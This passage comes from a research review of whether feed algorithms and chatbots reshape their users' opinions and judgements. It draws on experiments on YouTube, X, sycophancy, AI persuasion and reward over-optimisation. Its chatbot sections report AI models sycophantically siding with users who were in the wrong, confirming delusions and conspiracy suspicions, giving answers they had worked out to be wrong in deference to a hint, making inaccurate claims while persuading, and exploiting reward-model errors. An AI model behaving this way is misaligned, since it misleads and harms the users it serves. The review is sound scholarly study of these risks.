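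Behaviour changed more. The share of liberal videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower with one-sided recommendations than with balanced ones, about the difference that random clicking would have produced. For liberals, the share was 6 points higher. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when recommendations were one-sided. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner, perhaps because the sample leaned liberal and they disliked the videos they were offered.

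A system trained on watch time would learn from these differences to cater to viewers' existing preferences. The extra minutes came in the same session, and opinions hardly changed, so a change in opinion cannot explain them. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the few people whose opinions shifted went on to watch more, so the experiments provide no evidence that such shifts would increase later watch time.

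Given these results, Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to people who claim that algorithms polarise their users. That is fair for claims about large, immediate effects but less fair for claims about slow ones, because the first three experiments could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 2 to 4 points. Suppose a weekly session moved a person by half a point, which the experiments would probably not have detected. In the earlier model of push and pull-back, if a tenth of the person's total shift faded each week, they would settle 5 points from where they started.

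Liu and colleagues defend the length of their experiments by comparing them with others in the same journal, where the median exposure to persuasive material was 101 seconds and many of the effects were strong. The comparison shows that 23 minutes is long enough for a message to persuade someone, but not whether the effects of a hundred such sessions would add up. The researchers say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

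### What YouTube offers its most partisan viewers

To see how real recommendations treat people over a longer run of videos, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts. Their method had four steps:

1. They took a run of 120 videos that a real person had watched, from a US panel of desktop users.
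2. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three ignored the person's choices and picked only from the recommendations: the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.
4. The researchers compared how partisan the videos were.

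Bots copied 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from heavy consumers of far-right videos. The bots that then relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the people they had copied. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the most partisan viewers. Following recommendations for longer did not lead to more extreme videos, and a separate test on far-left viewers had similar results.

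In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a centrist would watch. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had essentially disappeared from the sidebar. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

This is evidence against Russell's specific prediction that recommenders gain by pushing people towards political extremes. If that were right, we would expect YouTube to offer partisans more extreme videos than they chose for themselves, or at least to keep offering the kind they used to watch after their choices had changed. The evidence covers only the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of what it called borderline content.

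The experiment provides no evidence about changes in people, because bots have no opinions or tastes to change. In the comparison, the real person's viewing also counts as an expression of their own preferences, but YouTube's recommendations may have helped form those preferences years earlier. The experiment therefore can't show whether any change in viewers raised YouTube's later scores.

### Turning the algorithm on

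In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, called "For you", and a chronological one, called "Following". This let Gauthier and colleagues run an experiment without the company's cooperation. Through the polling firm YouGov, they recruited active US users, recorded which feed each person already used, and randomly assigned each to one of the two. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks and then surveyed them again. A total of 4,965 people completed the experiment.

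The study combined two experiments. In one, about half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed had to switch to the algorithmic feed. In the other, about half of the 3,759 people who had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, had to switch to the chronological feed. The table shows how much the people who switched differed from those who kept their original feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks on X | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
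|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 pp | −1.6 pp |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |
| Followed a political activist | +2.3 pp | −0.7 pp |

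All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of 100 people, ranked from most liberal to most conservative, to about 55th place.

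The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21 s.d.) because it comes from a fairly small group. The algorithm had no measurable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, while opinions about current events are easier to change.

Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the change. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%, yet Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The sample is too small to compare the parties reliably, but the pattern fits Mercier's view that people are good at rejecting messages that contradict what they already believe.

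### Why switching off can miss the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in some participants' feeds. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one. For news organisations, the shares were 11% and 27%. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they already followed.

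A woman who joins X might see an activist's posts in her algorithmic feed and follow him. If researchers moved her to the chronological feed two years later, she would still see his posts every day and her opinions would not change. The experiment would find no effect, even though the algorithm had already changed her views.

Slow fading alone would not explain why the two experiments differ. In the model of push and pull-back, adding a new push for seven weeks moves people as far as removing an old one for seven weeks, but in the opposite direction. If the pull-back is too weak to undo a change in seven weeks, the push also needs more than seven weeks to produce most of that change. Something must therefore keep pushing after the algorithm is removed, and a list of followed accounts can do this.

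Suppose the algorithm has moved the woman 1 point, she loses a tenth of her current shift each week, and the accounts she follows supply half of the push. Seven weeks after the switch, she has moved back about a quarter of a point, and she will never move back more than half a point. The measured effect would be a quarter of the true effect. If the accounts supply the whole push, the measured effect would be zero.

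The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 s.d. Instead it rose by 0.02, and the larger group made this estimate more precise. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true value between −0.03 and 0.06.

A more serious possibility is that the two groups differed to begin with. People have to choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly to the algorithm.

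The researchers also did not follow the same people as they switched the algorithm on and then off. Those who switched it on were still using it when they answered the final survey. The experiment therefore shows directly that the algorithm changed opinions, but gives only indirect evidence that the change would last after people stopped using it.

Even so, it considerably weakens the null result from Meta. Attitudes would stay the same after the algorithm was removed if it had no effect, but also if its effect lasted. Experiments that took people off Facebook, and so also cut them off from the accounts they followed, found some political effects. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. During the 2020 election, leaving Facebook and Instagram reduced reported support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

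X may also differ from Facebook. It was unusually political, and its conservative tilt in 2023 could have reflected the preferences of its owner, Elon Musk, as well as training on engagement. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company. If someone did tilt the feed deliberately, its effect on opinions would be evidence of how easily a feed can change people, but not of whether training on engagement alone leads it to do so.

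### What the change was worth to X

Switching the algorithm on also raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but this may not be because people changed. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The posts' greater popularity could explain all of the extra engagement.

Engagement fell by only 0.06 s.d. when people switched the algorithm off. One would expect this if the algorithm had led people to develop interests and follow accounts that kept them engaged without it. However, the difference between 0.14 and 0.06 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

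The increase in activist accounts that people followed is more suggestive. Follows persist, and people probably react more often to posts from accounts they follow than other users do. X's ranking model, which predicts such reactions, could then score higher with the same posts. This comes closer to evaluator-shaping than anything in the Meta or YouTube experiments, and it could happen without anyone planning it. But it is an assumption that following more activists leads people to engage more. Testing it would require showing the same feed to people who had used the algorithm and people who hadn't, and comparing their reactions.

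It is also unclear how much of the change is in the person. If the woman's opinions persist only because an activist's posts keep arriving, clearing her list of followed accounts might undo much of the effect. The change would still raise X's scores for as long as she kept the list.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by testing how readily 11 leading AI models tell people that they are right. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's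 signature.

Three experiments with a total of 2,405 people compared a chatbot that approved of the user's conduct with one that disapproved. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment by Cheng and colleagues | People | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
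|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| The participant's own past conflict, in a live chat of eight turns | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are large compared with those of one-sided YouTube recommendations, which moved opinions by at most 5 points out of 100. The smallest change in conviction was 1.04 points on a scale that spans six, which corresponds to 17 points out of 100. The comparison is loose, since people probably hold firmer opinions about gun control than about who was at fault in a quarrel. The replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

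The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives in the live chat. Approval changed conviction about half as much as in the first experiment, and willingness to repair about a third as much. People may be more open to advice about a stranger's quarrel than about one they have already thought through. The smaller effects give some support to the sceptics' claim that people's own experience limits how much a system can change them.

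Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to conviction or willingness to repair. The effects remained after accounting for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. This is an important limit, since the groups could differ because approval made people surer of themselves, because disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. If disapproval caused most of the difference, the results would mainly show that a critical chatbot can make people more willing to apologise. That would be reassuring about frank chatbots and would give much less reason for alarm about flattering ones.

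The researchers also measured everything right after a single conversation. A person who feels vindicated in the evening may apologise the next morning. In a separate experiment on AI persuasion, the effects of conversations faded substantially within months. There is no obvious reason to expect the effect of a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel to last longer, unless the user returns for the same reassurance.

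Participants who used the approving chatbot rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality, reported 6–9% more trust in it and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's approval causes harm but also drives engagement, so companies have little reason to remove it.

That is a good argument that training on approval will produce flattery, but it doesn't show that the change in people raises the score. Participants may have liked the chatbot because it agreed with them, which is catering. They may also have become surer of themselves without this affecting their ratings. The conversation would count as shaping only if it changed how they rated later replies, for instance by making criticism harder to bear. A second conversation in which both groups received the same replies could have tested this.

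### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Experiments that encourage people to cut off their friends or believe in conspiracies would be unethical, so evidence on the most serious changes has to come from observation. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used language models to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for potential distortion of users' beliefs, judgements or actions.

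Severe potential for distortion was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or supply invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers estimate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

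Some users showed signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, they appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These rates are probably too low, because users who regret something later may never return to the conversation to say so.

The conversations show how catering can change beliefs. Claude seldom invented a false idea. More often, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built a more elaborate suspicion on that agreement. Potential distortions of reality usually became more serious as the conversation went on. In one group of about 50 conversations, users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships or preparing public announcements.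 Most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret.

These users may resemble Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. But Bob started as an opponent, whereas many users in the December conversations arrived with a suspicion. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user's ratings rose after the belief took hold, whether the belief lasted, or what the user would have believed without Claude.

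### More risk, or different users?

In the rated sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise came at about the same time as the release of two more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

The growth position would predict such a rise, but the data don't rule out other explanations. The rise took several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. People discussed sensitive subjects more often as the year went on, but that can't explain the whole rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings.

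A better model can raise the share of rated conversations that carry a risk of distortion without changing any user or making any conversation more dangerous. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations carry this risk and 40 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 80 rated conversations remain and 5 of them still carry the risk, so the share rises from 5% to 6.3%.

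A rise in thumbs-ups for risky conversations would strengthen the behaviour only if the company trained on those thumbs-ups or on another signal that agrees with them. The researchers tested this with a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and checked how the preference model's choices changed as it picked from more of those replies.

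The share of replies that took over the user's judgement did not change substantially. The preference model neither rewarded such replies, as the users' own ratings might have, nor discouraged them. The prompts were artificial, and other companies' models may behave differently. Still, the result means that if users change in a way that leads them to give more thumbs-ups, the score that a chatbot is trained on need not rise. Whether it does depends on a choice the company makes.

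## Whether persuasion and sycophancy grow with capability

To find out whether more capable chatbots influence their users more, researchers would need to test several systems of different capability in the same way, and nobody seems to have done this for evaluator-shaping itself. Researchers have instead compared weaker and stronger language models on how well they persuade people on request and how readily they agree with users who are wrong. They have also studied how far training can push a model's score before the score stops reflecting what people want.

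### Persuasion and scale

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and instructed 19 language models to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference in average rating afterwards between the participants it tried to persuade and a control group who had no such conversation.

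Scale here means only the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. The model with the most used more than 10,000 times as much as the one with the least. Companies' own models differ in post-training as well as in scale, so comparing them directly would not separate the effects of the two. The researchers therefore also gave a set of open models, which anyone can download and retrain, the same post-training on 100,000 example conversations.

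Among these matched models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The largest model had about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest, so at this rate the two would differ by 6.8 points. Across all the models, including the companies' own, each tenfold increase added 1.59 points.

This is the best evidence that a system's influence over people can rise with scale. But the rise is slow, because each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. The leading models of the time moved people by about 10.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a model with ten times as much compute as those models would move people 1.59 points more, and one with a hundred times as much would move them 3.19 points more.

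Among models with the companies' own post-training, the slope was only 0.32 points, and its interval (−1.18 to 1.85) includes zero. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok-3 used about 12 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Based on the overall slope, Grok-3 should have moved people 1.7 points more than GPT-4o, but it moved them 0.4 points more than the August 2024 version and 2.7 points less than the March 2025 version.

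The interval also includes 1.59, so scale may still matter in these models, and differences in post-training that nobody outside the companies can see may be hiding its effect. But the slopes of the two groups differed by more than chance would explain, so the matched models' slope is an unreliable guide to commercial products.

Smaller studies add little evidence. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also reports that larger models persuade better, but it tested persuasion on another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which may not respond as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier experiments and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The choice of model had no consistently significant effect on its own, probably because there were too few studies to detect one.

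### Persuasion and post-training

The two versions of GPT-4o are apparently the same size but differ in their post-training. In a head-to-head test, the March 2025 version moved people 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version. At the overall rate at which persuasion rises with compute, a company would need about 160 times the compute to get the same gain from scale. The March version came out a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, but outsiders cannot tell whether the two involved similar training.

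Hackenburg and colleagues also deliberately made models more persuasive. They trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to change their belief most.

For two open models, this method added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. It raised the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had about 50 times as much compute. Training the open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

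Unlike training on thumbs-ups, this selection rewarded changes in people directly.

The same method added only 0.63 points to the companies' own models. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. People who expect influence to grow with capability assume that more capable models' outputs differ more in how much they change people, but the more heavily trained models in this experiment seem to have varied less. But the researchers chose only among replies to the same instructions, and they think choosing across different instructions would probably work better.

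The table compares these gains with others from the same experiments.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | 1.83 |
| Ten times the compute, companies' own post-training | 0.32 (could be zero) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model choosing replies, companies' models | 0.63 |
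| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The small gain from personalisation counts against the idea that knowing a user is a major source of influence. The models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and political party. No version gained more than a point. But a chatbot that has talked to someone for a year has far more information about them, and the user may have become attached to it, which a nine-minute conversation can't reproduce.

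In most of the more persuasive settings, the model made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. When instructed to rely on facts and evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a side effect. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, several of whose researchers worked on the study, offers the possible explanation that a model required to keep producing claims may eventually run out of reliable ones.

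Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that instructing models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less so. Overall, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Persuasion at human speed

The newer experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* help to show which kind of capability makes AI persuasive. They compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of human persuaders. The strongest group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for cash prizes. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further.

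Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The researchers then held the AI's message length and speed close to the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

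The AI's advantage over these experts therefore came from how much it could write in the time available, with little sign that it chose better arguments. This advantage depends more on range of action than on scale, since small models can also write much faster than people. It may have a ceiling, because a reader can take in only so much text. A sceptic could add that the limited AI did no better than very good human persuaders, whom people have lived with for a long time, but a chatbot need not write at human speed.

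Persuasion also affected what people did with money. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to raise money for Save the Children from participants, who could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. In a follow-up four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

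The AI's average effect was 9.4 points in the 2025 study and 13.9 in the first two of the newer experiments, but the two sets of experiments are too different to show a trend over time. The newer ones covered only ten issues, which the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue, and gave every model the instructions that had worked best in 2025.

Much of the immediate persuasive effect fades over time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the newer experiments, 1.9 of an initial 12.9 points remained after five to ten months.

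### Sycophancy across sizes and generations

Training on approval rewards sycophancy more directly than it rewards political persuasion, and early studies suggested that sycophancy would get worse as models grew. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) traces this idea to Ethan Perez and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2022, and to Sharma and colleagues. Both groups treated sycophancy as an unwanted result of larger models and of training on human feedback.

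Jerry Wei and colleagues followed in 2023 with tests on Google's Flan-PaLM models, in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. According to De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, models of every size answered almost perfectly without pressure but gave up correct answers when the user claimed authority and stated a false belief. As the title of Wei's paper indicates, the remedy was more training, on synthetic data, which a developer could apply without making the model smaller.

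Later tests disagree about size. In some, larger models resisted pressure better, in one they were easier to influence, and in another there was no clear pattern. The experiment by De Marez and colleagues explains part of the disagreement. They tested 56 open models, with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters, on questions that each model could already answer. They then added pressure towards a wrong answer, such as a confident user or an expert's opinion, and measured

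margin = ln P(right answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

A model switches to a wrong answer when pressure pushes this margin below zero. Suppose a model starts with a margin of 2, which means an 88% chance of the right answer if there are only two options. Pressure that lowers the margin by 3 leaves it at −1, with a 27% chance of the right answer, so the model switches. Under the same pressure, a model that starts with a margin of 5 ends at 2 and keeps its answer. Counting wrong answers therefore cannot show whether a model resisted because it was more confident in the right answer to begin with or because pressure moved it less.

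Among models with instruction tuning (their developers' post-training), larger ones were surer of the truth and harder to push. In 94% of paired comparisons, the larger model kept the higher margin under pressure. Without instruction tuning, larger models were still surer of the truth but slightly easier to push.

Post-training also had different effects at different sizes. Overall, it cut the rate at which models gave way from 23.3% to 16.3%. But in 6 of 23 pairs the tuned model was less robust than the untuned one, and in 5 of those 6 the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers who compared only small models could therefore conclude that post-training makes sycophancy worse, while those who compared larger ones could conclude the opposite.

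*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern on medical questions. Sycophancy fell clearly as models grew in the Qwen 3 family (1.7 to 235 billion parameters), but the trend was weaker in the Llama 3 family.

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) found the reverse on hard maths problems that came with a misleading hint, where stronger models followed the hint more often. The older GPT-3.5 never followed it on the hard problems, because they were too difficult for it to build an argument around the hint, but it did so 24–32% of the time on easier ones. In eight traced cases where a leading model gave way, it consistently worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hint's answer anyway. This is a small sample, but more knowledge would not have prevented these errors.

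All these tests have correct answers, and larger models resist partly because they have learned those answers better. This helps little when a user asks whether her novel is brilliant or whether she was right to walk out on her sister. When Cheng and colleagues tested leading models on personal disputes, the models often sided with people who were in the wrong.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). Responses averaged 3.27 when prompts demanded praise for the user's intelligence or abilities, compared with 1.72 when they asked for help with unethical plans. Without special instructions, the average across all prompts rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

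A short instruction to put truth above agreement lowered the average from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than any between generations. This supports the set-up position, since the instruction changed neither the model's scale nor its training. One independent researcher did the audit, and the main judge was itself a Gemini model. However, DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, mostly agreed with its verdicts.

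Measured sycophancy also depends on how the question is asked. Ben Natan and Tsur asked four leading models to settle factual bets between the user and a friend. All four favoured whichever answer came last. They also tended to agree with the user when this harmed nobody else, but when it meant that a friend would lose the bet, Claude and Mistral favoured the friend too much. Some of the rises and falls in sycophancy between model generations may therefore come from the wording of the test.

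### When a score parts from the goal

Capability could also matter during post-training. A reward model only imitates people's judgements, and the harder a chatbot is trained to score well on it, the more the chatbot may exploit the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called over-optimisation, at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

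The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They used this model to label the better reply in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and scored the results with the larger one. The larger model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

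When the chatbot writes n replies and the smaller reward model picks one, the stand-in's score follows

score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the replies from the chatbot's starting behaviour, and it grows slowly with n. The constant α describes the early benefit, and β describes how quickly the smaller reward model becomes misleading. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing among 16 replies gives a gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 replies and drops to 0.75 with 22,000.

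Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller models' errors are independent noise that follows a bell curve, the stand-in's score should keep rising, as shaping did in the earlier worked example. It fell, so something else must be happening, such as selection finding unusual replies that the score badly misjudges. This fits the growth position's argument that a sharper search matters most when the worrying behaviours are rare and strong.

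The results on size give less support to the view that these problems grow with capability. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data gave better results, so a more capable judge was harder to exploit. The size of the chatbot made little difference. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the training, but both peaked after about the same amount of optimisation, and each had nearly the same gap between its two scores. Only two chatbots were tested, both small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about much larger ones.

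Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Their formula, which closely fits their experiments, is roughly

greatest gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K is the amount of optimisation, measured as the distance from the starting model, and M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it doubles the safe amount of optimisation but raises the greatest gain by only about 41%. Collecting many more ratings therefore gives a company only slightly more room.

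In both studies the stand-in for humans never changes, so neither could detect evaluator-shaping. In a real product, the people who give the next round of ratings have been using the chatbot. If training has made it flatter them heavily, users whose standards haven't changed will rate it lower, and the next round of training can correct the problem. But users who have come to expect flattery will keep rating it highly, and nothing will prompt a correction.

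### From persuasion to shaping

Language models become more persuasive on request as their training compute grows, if their post-training stays the same. Of the relationships considered here, this is the only well-established increase with capability. Sycophancy does not consistently rise or fall with capability, although larger instruction-tuned models tend to be less sycophantic on questions that have a correct answer.

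The established rise is also gradual. In the earlier model of push and pull-back, a person's resting point moves in proportion to the push. If a chatbot's push grows in line with its measured persuasiveness, ten times the compute moves that point about 15% further away (1.59 points on a base of 10.6). The change in post-training between the two versions of GPT-4o would move it about 40% further, with no increase in scale.

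But these models had instructions to persuade people of a particular position, whereas blind selection favours only the changes that raise a system's scores. Persuading someone to support cheaper rail fares does not make them rate the chatbot's next answer more highly.

Training on approval could still plausibly make AI more persuasive. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed in the 2026 experiments, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, and their enjoyment fell by about 6. Replies full of claims therefore seem to please people as well as persuade them, and participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Persuasion may itself explain some of the higher ratings, since people whom the AI has convinced may think better of its arguments. But if the pattern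 holds in everyday use, a company that trains on such ratings will unintentionally make its chatbot more persuasive, and the chatbot will move users towards whatever views its answers already support.

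## Whether the checks hold against more capable systems

Even if more capable systems push their users harder, the users may not end up any further from where they started. Friends, news and experience pull people back, dissatisfied users can leave for a rival, developers can withdraw a bad version, and companies can train on judgements that don't come from users. The sceptics' argument depends on these checks staying strong as systems improve.

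### Other influences

In the model of push and pull-back, an attitude settles a/k points from where it began, where a is the weekly push and k is the fraction of the shift that fades each week. Nobody has measured k for everyday use of a chatbot, but persuasion experiments allow a rough estimate. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. Suppose the same fraction of the remaining shift fades every week, which makes the decay exponential. A month has about 4.35 weeks, so

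(1 − k)^4.35 = 0.4

and k is about 0.19.

That pull-back is fairly strong. A shift loses half its size in a little over three weeks, and the effect of a steady push levels off at about 5.3 times the weekly push. A push of 0.1 points a week would move someone by only about half a point, however many years it lasted. The effect would reach 94% of its final size within three months, so the short experiments that found little would be good evidence that the long-run effect is small too.

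But the exponential assumption does not fit the longer follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. At a pull-back of 0.19 a week, about 1% of a shift should remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The AI's effect started at 12.9 points, so at most 0.13 points should have remained at the follow-up, but the measured effect was 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). Most of a shift seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer.

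The table shows what a push of 0.1 points a week would do under three assumptions about how its effect fades. All three fit the 40% that remained after one month. The last two also fit the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up, after a median wait of ten months.

| How each push fades | Shift after 13 weeks | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it fades at 19% a week | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
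| 23% of it fades at 1% a week, the rest at 28% | 0.55 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 15% of it never fades, the rest fades at 24% a week | 0.53 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

After three months the three cases are almost identical, but after ten years the largest shift is 15 times the smallest. The 8.0 is very uncertain, because the interval around the 1.9 points implies a range of about 2 to 14. The calculation also combines two sets of experiments that used different models and issues. Still, it suggests that other influences are good at undoing a push that stops but may be much worse at containing one that continues for years.

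Reshaping could still grow with capability unless people's drift back toward their earlier views strengthens as the persuasion does. There was no sign of this in the follow-up. The AI moved people further than the human persuaders did, and at least as large a share of its effect lasted (14% against 5%). The researchers had reason to expect a smaller share to last, because the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections.

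The estimate of 0.19 also combines two processes that capability could affect differently, forgetting arguments and hearing contrary ones. People would keep forgetting even if nobody around them disagreed with the system, but how many contrary arguments they hear depends on where they get their information.

### When the other influences also come through AI

The participants in these experiments lived among friends, newspapers and search engines that mostly had nothing to do with the chatbot that had persuaded them. Suppose instead that a share s of the pull-back comes through people or systems that the AI has already shifted by the same amount. That share no longer pulls, so the resting point becomes

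a / (k(1 − s))

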